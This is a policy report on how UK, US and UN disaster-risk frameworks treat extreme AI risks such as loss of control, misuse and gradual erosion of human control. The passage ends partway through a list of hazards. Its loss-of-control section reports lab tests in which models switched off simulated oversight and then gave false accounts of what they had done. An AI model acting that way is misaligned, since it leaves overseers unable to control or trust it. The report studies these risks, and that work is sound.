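# Extreme AI Risks in Disaster Risk Reduction and National Risk Assessment

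## How disaster planning works and what counts as an extreme AI risk

Disaster risk reduction is the policy field in which governments try to prevent new disaster risk, reduce existing risk and prepare for whatever remains. Much of this work relies on lists of risks. Many governments rank the most serious dangers to their country in a national risk assessment, which is often secret, and some publish a shorter version called a risk register. The United Nations also keeps a shared catalogue of hazards that countries can draw on. These lists commonly include floods, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and chemical explosions. Catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence are newer to them, and governments have not settled whether they belong there.

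River flooding in the United Kingdom illustrates what listing a risk in a national register involves. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) lists it as risk 53b. The scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, and it scores 4 out of 5 for impact and 3 out of 5 for likelihood. In England, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) is responsible for the risk, and its minister answers to Parliament for the plans. National registers usually have no entry, scenario, score or responsible ministry for an AI system that escapes human control.

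Governments have begun to record AI risks outside their main risk registers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) answered a parliamentary question about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the register by pointing to a separate analysis of long-term risks and to an AI risk register that the science department keeps.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Whether a river flood causes a disaster depends on what is in the water's path and how easily the water can harm it. Planners distinguish these factors using terms that an intergovernmental working group recommended to the United Nations in 2016. The hazard is the process, phenomenon or activity that can do the damage, in this case the rising river. Exposure is the presence of people, homes and other assets in the area the hazard can reach. England's Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties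 are in areas at risk of flooding, a number that climate change could raise to 8 million by 2050. *Vulnerability* (2017), from the UN's disaster office, UNDRR, defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and buildings easier to harm. A tenant who has no right to fit a flood barrier to the door is more vulnerable than the owner next door, even though the same water reaches both.

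A council cannot stop the rain, but it can limit exposure by refusing to let builders put houses on a flood plain, or reduce vulnerability by helping residents move their power sockets up the wall. *Understanding disaster risk*, an introduction on PreventionWeb, the UN disaster office's information site, therefore states that "Hazards do not have to turn into disasters." The working group also added the term capacity, meaning the resources and skills with which a community copes. It defined disaster risk as the potential loss over a given period, worked out probabilistically from hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity.

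### From prevention to recovery

Governments also divide disaster work by when it happens. Prevention means avoiding new risk, for instance by not building houses on flood plains, and reducing existing risk with walls and embankments. Preparedness covers arrangements made before a flood. In England, the Flood Forecasting Centre aims to give at least three days' warning of a river flood, and more than 100 specialist rescue teams are on standby. During the response, the Environment Agency operates the defences and warns the public, while local services bring in pumps and temporary barriers and evacuate people. Recovery takes far longer. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, the register's 2023 entry on river floods, describes a recovery of more than two years, with contaminated farmland and effects on residents' mental and physical health that last for years.

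Planners do not expect prevention to succeed completely. The UN calls the risk that remains "residual risk." This risk is the reason to maintain rescue teams, emergency funds and insurance even where there is a good flood wall.

### How the UK assesses a risk

The UK Government keeps its full National Security Risk Assessment secret but publishes a public version, the National Risk Register. The *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. It uses the same likelihood bands and time windows as the 2023 and 2025 editions, which give more detail.

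Ministries begin the process by looking for dangers in their own fields that are serious enough to include. Under an older version of the internal method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public, a risk had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or pose a serious threat to national security. It also generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the coming year or, for an attack, credible evidence that someone had the intent and the means and that the country was vulnerable to it. Officials could place a proposal "under review" if its effects would not stretch central government, it was too improbable, it resembled a more likely risk already on the list, its description was too specific, or there was too little evidence to assess it. The 2026 guide has no numerical minimum for likelihood.

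The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, names a lead department for each risk on the list, usually the one that already makes policy in the area. HM Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to financial services. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) sets out the lead department's duties, which are to watch for the risk, assess it, try to prevent it, prepare and test plans, lead the national response and, if necessary, lead the recovery. The lead can pass from one department to another between these stages. In 2023 Defra led on responding to floods in England and the housing ministry led on recovering from them. When it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and coordinates the response until a department takes over. Since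 the Covid-19 Inquiry, the Cabinet Office has also become co-leader for "whole-system" risks, those whose effects run across government and society. The UK Government still kept the lead-department model, arguing that the bodies with day-to-day responsibility have the expertise and the contacts.

The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. In the 2023 entry for river flooding, the water comes at night after two weeks of rain, spills over the defences and breaches some of them. The older method explains that every risk needs the same type of scenario because officials could otherwise compare the best case of one danger with the worst case of another. Excluding the extremes before scoring keeps plans in proportion, and it means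 that even the top impact score represents a plausible catastrophe rather than the worst conceivable one.

Panels from industry, local services, charities and universities review the scenario and the figures alongside government specialists. Their job is to find inconsistent scores, point out weak evidence and guard against groupthink.

The owner then estimates the scenario's likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, the owner uses data, models and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks such as terrorism and cyberattack, the period is two years because these threats change faster. Reliable statistics on attacks are rare, so analysts combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability into a single percentage. Each estimate falls into one of five bands.

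| Likelihood score | Chance within the window | Per year, accidents and natural hazards (five-year window) | Per year, malicious threats (two-year window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | 0.04 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | 0.2 to 1% | 0.5 to 2.5% |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | 1 to 5.6% | 2.5 to 13% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13% |

The yearly columns are simple arithmetic and assume the same chance every year. On that assumption, the river flood's score of 3 corresponds to between a 1-in-500-year and a 1-in-100-year event. An attack is roughly two and a half times likelier in any given year than an accident with the same score, because its window is shorter. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that the top band starts as low as 25% because everything in the assessment is a relatively unlikely event.

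Impact is scored from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The owner estimates harm along seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The scale is logarithmic, so each score represents a multiple of the harm at the score below, and the top score covers everything above 1,000 deaths. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, states that the scoring concentrates on harm inside the UK even when the event happens abroad.

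The two scores determine the risk's square on a five-by-five matrix. The pandemic scenario, for instance, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Scores also have a confidence rating, and in the 2023 and 2025 editions, lines extending from each risk's dot show how uncertain its position is. Under the older internal method, the square helped officials decide what sort of plan to write. Severe and comparatively likely risks, in the red part of the matrix, were candidates for their own specific plans, while limited and moderate risks could share generic plans. Officials judged severe but less likely risks case by case.

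This kind of generic planning is called all-hazards planning. The government prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of power and water, and it keeps stockpiles and response teams that can be used in any emergency. This is also why the register is not meant to be complete. Officials choose a representative range of risks, on the theory that a country prepared for those will be partly prepared for risks the register leaves out.

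### Acute and chronic risks

The risks discussed so far are acute, meaning discrete events, limited in time, that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous, long-term challenges that wear down security, the economy or a way of life. The 2026 guide gives climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as examples. The older internal method kept both kinds in one assessment by rewriting each chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period. From 2022 the UK Government left chronic risks out of the National Security Risk Assessment, and it now treats 26 of them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis*.

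It did this because scores for probability and impact work less well for systemic problems with no clear beginning or end. For these, analysts instead use futures and systems thinking to explore how a trend might develop and what it would affect. Chronic risks call mainly for changes in policy and strategy, while acute risks call mainly for rescue teams and emergency powers. But the two kinds make each other worse. A warmer climate brings more floods, and a pandemic kills more people if antibiotics no longer work on the infections that follow. The owners of acute risks must therefore show at every update how chronic risks, including AI, appear in their scenarios or make them worse.

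### Global catastrophic and existential risk

The UN vocabulary distinguishes a small-scale disaster, which affects local communities, from a large-scale one, which affects a society and requires national or international assistance. Even in a large-scale disaster, someone can still send help. Researchers use two other terms for losses more severe than this.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large losses worldwide. One common threshold is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which today is more than 800 million people. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on the subject, set a much lower one. They considered that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would clearly qualify and ten thousand deaths would not, but they did not set an exact cutoff. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, under 3% of those then alive,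 so it counts as a global catastrophe by their standard but falls well short of the 10% threshold.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Most of the disagreement is about its second half, because judging whether humanity has lost its prospects requires a view of what they were and why they were worth having. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 avoids this difficulty by limiting the term to extinction. If everyone survived but people permanently lost any say over their future, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act.

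An extreme AI risk is a global catastrophic or existential risk in which AI is a main cause. The term applies however likely the risk is, and whether the catastrophe would unfold within hours or over decades.

### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the dangers of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and over 100 experts guided it, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its evidence stops before December 2025. AI has advanced since then, so the capabilities it reports are a minimum, and its statements about what AI could not yet do are now less reliable.

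In the loss-of-control route, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues identified three conditions for this. First, the systems must have the necessary abilities, such as deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans and copying themselves to new machines. Second, they must tend to use those abilities against human wishes, either because somebody directs them to or because training has left them with goals that nobody intended. In one small demonstration of unintended goals, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Third, people must deploy the systems where they can do damage, for example with access to power grids or cloud computing. In laboratory tests, models told to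 reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The settings were contrived, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not operate independently for as long as a real loss of control would require. They also reported that the length of task AI agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Experts disagree sharply about where this leads. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

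The second route is misuse, in which a user directs the system to do harm. Biological misuse is the gravest case because an infectious agent can spread far beyond the place of its release. One study in the review found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to establish how much this raises the danger. Attackers still have to obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult procedures, and researchers measure the help models give with harmless stand-in tasks because direct tests might break weapons treaties. The evidence on cyberattacks comes closer to real operations. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system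 found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws first, and it is unclear from the review which side gains more. In the UK's method, AI misuse mainly affects the attackers' capability, one of the three components of a malicious risk's likelihood score.

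Human control could erode gradually as people and institutions hand over one decision after another because the AI is quicker or cheaper, until they depend on it too heavily to stay in control. This could happen without an AI resisting control or a user intending harm. Bengio and colleagues called this "passive" loss of control and discussed it much less than the active kind. Their evidence on human autonomy is about individuals. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestion when the correction took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. These findings make the mechanism believable on a small scale, but the link to a whole society losing the ability to govern itself is still theoretical. Gradual erosion would also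 have no date of onset, so it fits the UK's definition of a chronic risk much more easily than that of an acute one. An AI-assisted release of a pathogen would clearly be acute, while a loss of control could take either form, depending on how fast it unfolded and how soon anyone noticed.

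## Where AI stands in national risk assessments

The UK Government has treated AI as a long-term trend rather than an emergency to plan for in every edition of its National Risk Register since 2023. The 2023 and 2025 editions list no AI scenario among their acute risks, and the new entries officials announced in 2026 don't include one either. The science and technology department keeps scenarios for loss of control over AI in a separate register. In the United States, an assessment of worldwide catastrophes that Congress requested includes AI alongside nuclear war and supervolcanoes.

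### The 2023 and 2025 registers

AI entered the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) as a chronic risk, separate from the 89 acute risks that the register covered under nine themes. The chapter on method described it briefly, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, but AI had no risk number, reasonable worst-case scenario, scores or place on the matrix.

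Officials wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", but neither of their two examples was an emergency: AI could increase misinformation and disinformation, or make the economy less competitive if the country handled it badly. Most of the remaining text is about opportunities and policy, including the then-upcoming AI Safety Summit and a promised central team to monitor AI risks.

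Timing may explain some of this. The 2023 register came from a secret assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The same edition has entries for a malicious drone incident and a technological failure at a major retail bank, so the format evidently allowed officials to write an acute scenario around a single technology when they thought one was needed.

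The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*, published in January 2025, covers AI in less detail than the previous edition. It repeats the two examples almost word for word but drops the separate text. It adds a table of 26 chronic risks, with one line on AI, "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". The analysis behind the table was still classified. The list of acute risks no longer includes the drone entry and still has nothing on AI.

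### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published that analysis in July 2025 and gave AI a full four-page entry. It focused the entry on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and noted that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months. The definition covers three broad problems: progress that outpaces safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy.

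Much of the entry is about harm from ordinary use. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, which harm already disadvantaged groups the most. Automation threatens repetitive jobs, such as those in finance and insurance, and lower employment would reduce income tax revenue. The entry also covers privacy, copyright, energy use and unequal access to AI between countries.

The other large group of harms comes from people who misuse AI or tamper with it. Attackers can corrupt a model by inserting harmful material into its training data. Criminals can use AI to commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material, and AI can make disinformation more convincing and cyberattacks easier for novices. Officials expected open-source models to make less sophisticated attackers more capable in the short term. In the longer term, they thought countries might enter an arms race, which would make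 it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

Each entry in the analysis ends with a map of its connections to other risks. Two of the seven connections on the AI map lead to acute risks, one to cyberattack and the other to an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The gravest possibility appears only as a one-line note on the CBRN connection, "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons". Officials did not estimate how much AI adds to that danger. The 2025 register already had entries for CBRN attacks of three sizes and gave the largest the top impact score. The worst outcome that the AI entry describes was therefore already listed as an acute risk, with AI as one possible contributor.

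The AI entry does not mention loss of control or human extinction. It comes closest in the remark about progress outpacing safety measures and in a reference to "serious and novel security risks" that could emerge from AI. Its example mitigations include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but the entry does not mention the institute's work on whether AI systems could escape human control.

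The entry also has no worst-case scenario, because the analysis uses a different method from the register. Officials and academics first reviewed the literature on each risk. They then drew on existing government scenarios, or ran workshops where there were none, and finally mapped which risks were likely to interact. The analysis includes instructions for running a similar exercise, in which readers pick several chronic risks, imagine how they might combine, and follow the result from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. The worked example combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of cybersecurity staff, which leaves many firms exposed.

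These instructions give mixed guidance on extreme outcomes. They encourage participants to begin with a session in which no idea is too improbable, but they also warn against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and advise that the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. That advice is sensible for a company planning its recruitment, but it would tend to steer a workshop away from the scenarios that make up extreme AI risk. The published analysis does not show whether it had that effect on the AI entry, and officials may simply have thought the evidence for loss of control too weak.

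Officials described the analysis as a snapshot and planned a new one before the end of the current Parliament. The AI entry is already dated because it predates the incidents with AI agents that ministers reported to Parliament in 2026.

### Loss of control and the separate AI register

Other parts of the government were discussing loss of control openly by then. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate describes some of this work. The government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study emergency preparedness for loss-of-control incidents, and RAND published its report in July 2025, the same month as the Chronic Risks Analysis. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, included autonomous AI systems that might evade human control in his annual account of threats to the country. He presented this as a possible future risk and said he was not forecasting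 "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

In February 2026 a parliamentary question was tabled on whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied five days later but did not say whether it would. He said the government keeps all the register's risks under review so that they remain the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparedness. He added that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covers it. He also said that the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spans national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

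The UK Government does assess loss of control, although the National Risk Register does not include it. In his answer, Jarvis did not explain why scenarios that DSIT considers worth recording are not suitable for the main register. The older internal method allowed a proposal to be set aside if it was too unlikely, too vague or too similar to something already listed, but Jarvis gave none of these reasons.

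The government has said little publicly about DSIT's register. In February 2024, Saqib Bhatti, answering for the department, said that a team called the Central AI Risk Function owns it. The team assesses AI risks, monitors those on the register and identifies who in government should own each one, while DSIT handles measures that cut across departments. When asked in a follow-up question how many risks the register contained, the department gave no number but promised that publication would begin in spring 2024, according to its reply as reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. When Jarvis described the register two years later, he did not mention a published version or give any of its scenarios, scores or owners.

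The difference between the two registers matters for emergency planning. The assessment behind the main register also goes to local resilience forums, the groups in which police, fire services, councils and others plan for emergencies in their area. Each risk in that register has a lead department with a duty to plan for the response. In their answers about the AI register, the ministers describe assessment, monitoring and mitigation by central government, but they do not mention local responders or a plan for responding if a scenario happens.

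A second question, in February 2026, was about what mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied in March by citing two research programmes. One was the AI Security Institute's work on whether models could evade control and would be inclined to try. The other was the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. He named no committee, plan or department that would coordinate an emergency response. In a companion answer about the government's wider assessment of advanced AI, Narayan said the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative effects, and pointed mainly to the institute and to national security strategy.

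The Central AI Risk Function may have been doing this coordination. According to the House of Lords Library, it works with the AI Security Institute to coordinate efforts to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. But Narayan did not mention it in either answer, so it is hard to judge how far its role extends to emergencies.

### The 2026 register

The July 2026 edition was the first after Jarvis's answer, and it gave AI more prominence. In the Cabinet Office's press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), officials linked the new cyberattack entries to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. They counted seven new risks in a register that now has 95. The press release and accompanying guide together name eight, so the official count may treat some of them as scenarios of the same risk.

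Three of the eight scenarios are cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The others are a wider disruption to data infrastructure, a "digital resilience failure", interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. All eight describe something that happens to a service or an institution, and none has the behaviour of an AI system as its defining event.

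The cyber scenarios indicate how much harm officials had in mind. In the water scenario, an attacker installs destructive malware in a water company's control systems, and the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. Recovery could take several months, and some people would die. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in *Infosecurity Magazine*, reports that all three attacks have a likelihood of 5 to 25% over two years and a moderate impact, a band that covers up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

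The matching scores may not be three separate findings. In the 2023 and 2025 editions, officials grouped their most sensitive risks and gave each group the average score of its members. Cyberattacks on infrastructure were one such group, and the 2026 guide still refers to them under a single number. If officials averaged the scores again, the published score could hide one attack that is much worse than the others.

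In the guide, the UK Government wrote that it monitors how AI affects the risks on the register. It gave the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and more efficient and letting less skilled people attempt them. AI therefore counts here as something that makes attackers more capable, which raises the likelihood score.

The digital resilience failure scenario is more like an AI accident, because nobody has to intend it. Officials based it on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which began at the security company CrowdStrike. In the scenario, communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems all go down, along with many smartphones. It is rated 4 out of 5 for both impact and likelihood in the guide's matrix. A plan for this scenario would help with some of the consequences of losing control of an AI system, such as hospitals and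 banks without working computers. It would help less with the cause, because an AI system that had escaped control might copy itself elsewhere or interfere with engineers' attempts to remove it, unlike the faulty software in an ordinary outage.

According to the guide, the public register omits some highly sensitive areas or does not list them individually, so the classified National Security Risk Assessment could contain an AI scenario. Nothing in the public documents suggests that it does, though, and the 2026 guide still classes AI as a chronic risk.

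The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), was published with the register and has the same emphasis. It describes AI and other new technology as bringing large, overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and singles out cyberattacks and deepfakes. Its examples of incidents that required a response across government in the previous year include storms, heatwaves, terrorist attacks and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, but no AI incident.

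In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several cases over the summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had each reported incidents. These were far smaller than a global catastrophe, but they were discrete events with a beginning and an end, which is how the UK defines an acute risk. In October the government began to plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), did not mention the National Risk Register.

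Responsibility for such an emergency remained unclear. The Cabinet Office issued the October statement, and Narayan said that an AI Taskforce reporting directly to the prime minister was leading the wider programme. Work on incident response involved the National Cyber Security Centre, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and the AI Security Institute. A listed risk would normally have a lead department before an emergency began, but Narayan did not say which of these bodies, if any, would take that role.

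### The United States

Congress instead started with the most extreme outcomes and asked what could cause them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction, with a report to Congress every ten years.

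The Act requires the report to give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The report must also list potential threats even when they are very unlikely, explain what limits the government's ability to assess them, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the following decade. The Act's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies. AI belongs to the last group. FEMA must also add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal operational plans and test it in an exercise.

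RAND published its assessment in 2024. It covered six hazards: AI, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, collisions with asteroids or comets, and climate change that is both fast and severe. AI was the only emerging technology listed as its own hazard, although the pandemic category included engineered pathogens.

The longer time horizon considerably changes how likely such risks appear. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening over 30 years, with the same chance every year. Its chance is about 0.17% over the five years that the UK uses for accidents, which falls in the lowest of the UK's five likelihood bands, and about 0.07% over the two years used for malicious threats. The event would still be roughly thirty times likelier than the minimum of 1 in 100,000 a year in the older UK method, so it could qualify for the list and then look negligible on the likelihood scale.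 The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful for AI. If the danger grows as systems become more capable, an assessment that covers only the next few years will leave out most of it until it is close.

In March 2025, the White House ordered a more conventional national risk register, to be completed within 240 days. The order asked officials to identify and quantify natural and malign risks to national infrastructure and its users. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid easily fits that description, but loss of control of an AI system fits less well because it is not a natural event and may involve no malign intent.

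The table compares the US assessment under the 2022 Act with the UK documents. "Lead" means the body responsible for AI in each document. In the UK, this is not always a lead department in the emergency-planning sense.

| Document | Is AI listed? | Kind of risk | Worst case for AI | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register, 2023 and 2025 | Described, but not on the acute list | Chronic | None | None named |
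| UK Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | Yes, as one of 26 risks | Chronic | No scenario; the gravest link is to bioweapon design | None named in the AI entry |
| UK National Risk Register, 2026 | Discussed in the guide; not the subject of any new entry that officials named | Chronic, and a factor in cyberattacks | None in the guide | None named in the guide |
| DSIT's AI risk register | Yes, throughout | The full range of AI risks | Includes loss of control; ministers gave no details | DSIT's Central AI Risk Function |
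| US assessment under the 2022 Act | Yes, as one of six hazards | Global catastrophic and existential | The Act's scope extends to human extinction | Homeland Security and FEMA |

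## Where AI stands in the United Nations disaster framework

The main international agreement on disaster risk is broad enough to cover extreme AI risks, but the UN's shared list of hazards has no entry for AI. In 2023 the UN disaster office published two documents that treated AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. Experts revised the hazard list in 2025 but did not add AI.

### The Sendai Framework

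Governments adopted the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction at a UN conference in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. It runs until 2030 and sets seven global targets and four priorities: understanding disaster risk, governing it better, investing in resilience, and preparing for response and recovery. The agreement is voluntary, so countries report their own progress and face no penalty for leaving a hazard out of a national plan.

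The Sendai Framework covers disasters that are small or large, frequent or infrequent, sudden or slow, and natural or man-made, according to the scope clause reproduced in PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance*. The clause also covers "related environmental, technological and biological hazards and risks". All three routes to an AI catastrophe fit this wording. An AI-assisted release of a pathogen would be a biological hazard, an AI system that escaped control would be a technological one, and a gradual loss of human control would be a slow-onset disaster. The clause covers both sudden emergencies and slow trends, which the UK puts in separate documents.

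The clause also sets no minimum likelihood, unlike the older UK method. *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, from Dominica's Office of Disaster Management, gives the UN meanings of "frequent" and "infrequent", which depend on a disaster's probability and its return period (the average time between events of that kind). Nobody can calculate a return period for an AI catastrophe because none has happened, but the framework does not require a return period.

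It is less clear how well the framework suits the largest disasters. Even the UN's category of large-scale disasters implies that someone can still send help. The framework does not exclude extinction, but governments evidently had smaller events in mind. Several of its seven targets measure losses that have already occurred, such as deaths and economic damage. A country could meet those targets without doing anything about an unprecedented catastrophe.

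### Accidents, terrorism and war

The UN General Assembly adopted its current definition of a hazard in February 2017. UNDRR's *Hazard* defines one as a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or the economy, or degrade the environment. Human-induced hazards come entirely or mainly from human activities and choices.

An AI accident easily fits this definition. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage part of a power network, the agent does something its operators did not intend, and hospitals lose electricity. Deploying the agent was a human activity, and the definition does not require intent to harm. A loss of control over AI would be the same kind of case on a larger scale. A gradual loss of control could also qualify, because social disruption is enough even without deaths.

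A note to the definition excludes actual and potential armed conflicts and other "situations of social instability or tension", where national legislation and international humanitarian law (the laws of war) apply.

The note does not mention terrorism. If a terrorist used AI to make and release a pathogen in a peaceful country, the attack would be a crime but not an armed conflict. It could arguably count as "social instability or tension", although that seems a strained description of a single attack. But the pathogen would be a biological hazard whoever released it, and hospitals would have to treat the same patients.

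The note would exclude a state's use of AI against an enemy's power grid during a war. Because it excludes the risk of armed conflict as well as its occurrence, it also appears to exclude the possibility that AI advice to military commanders could push two nuclear powers into a war. That is a large gap for anyone concerned with extreme AI risk. Peacetime uses are harder to classify. If an intelligence service's autonomous hacking tool spread by mistake to hospitals in other countries, the definition would probably cover the damage, because it would come from a human activity without any armed conflict.

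The experts who compile the UN's hazard list have not kept to this exclusion. They worked from the 2017 definition, but their list includes international armed conflict, non-international armed conflict and chemical warfare agents. A proposal to add a military use of AI would therefore have precedents, although a government that opposed it could still cite the definition.

### The thematic study and the midterm review

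In 2022 UNDRR asked the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva non-profit that works with international bodies on global catastrophic risks, to study existential risk from new technology. UNDRR published the 61-page study, which covers AI and biotechnology, as *Existential risk and rapid technological change* in 2023. The institute argued that an existential catastrophe is becoming more likely because of technological development. It wrote that the risks from new technologies were often small compared with the benefits in the past, but that this is no longer so, and that the institutions that govern risk are struggling to keep up.

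The study also states that existential risk and technological hazards are within the scope of the Sendai Framework. The wording of the scope clause supports this, but the clause shows only that governments could use the framework for extreme AI risks. They have not agreed to do so.

UNDRR included the study among the submissions to the framework's midterm review, which took place in 2022 and early 2023. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance reports that the review's main report, published in March 2023, refers to the study several times. It also says the review mentions existential risks, risks from advanced AI, and synthetic biology that could be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. The institute had been promoting the subject and is describing its own influence.

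The institute also analysed the text of all the national reports that governments sent to the review and found that almost none mentioned technological risk. Extreme AI risk therefore seems to have entered the review through a commissioned study, with little sign that countries had asked for its inclusion.

The subject came up again in May 2023, when governments met in New York to discuss the review. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who had worked on strategic foresight at the OECD, told a panel that it was not obvious who in national governments or the UN should handle AI risk. He said the departments most involved with AI were usually trying to promote it, and he asked the disaster community to speak up about the dangers. India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, accepted that there were risks but compared AI with nuclear energy and the internet, which had also brought benefits and dangers. He asked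 whether governments wanted to encourage AI's development or create a fear that it could destroy the world.

Maxime Stauffer, the institute's co-chief executive, argued that no new framework was needed. He said the Sendai Framework already covered technological risks, but the disaster community was not dealing with them. According to the official summary, panellists encouraged that community to "incorporate and advocate for technological risk management approaches". This recommendation is about technology in general and does not commit any government to act on AI.

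### Which hazards could become global catastrophes

Stauffer was also the lead author of *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note that UNDRR published in September 2023, too late to influence the midterm review. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which known hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. The team came from UNDRR, the Simon Institute, University College London, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey.

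The Hazard Information Profiles are a list of 302 hazards that UNDRR and the International Science Council completed in 2021. According to UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), each profile defines a hazard, describes the science and any numerical thresholds, and gives examples of its causes, its effects and ways to manage it. UNDRR uses the names in its databases of disaster losses, so that a flood in one country goes under the same heading as a flood in another. The Maldives used the profiles to decide which hazards to analyse further for its 2024–2030 disaster strategy.

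Stauffer and colleagues reviewed the literature on global catastrophic and existential risk. They also surveyed experts from groups linked to UNDRR about which of the 302 hazards could escalate, and used 254 of the responses. They held two online consultations, one before and one after the survey, in which experts commented on the approach and the results.

They selected hazards by how far respondents agreed. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, which counted as 100% agreement. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, which counted as 49%. Hazards with fewer than five responses were dropped. The ten with the most agreement were:

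- large volcanic eruptions, through the gases and aerosols they release
- deadly pandemics
- microbes that resist antimicrobial drugs
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and the nuclear winter that could follow their use
- substances that emit harmful radiation
- breakdowns of infrastructure such as power grids and communications
- failures of, and attacks on, the Internet of Things, meaning networks of connected devices
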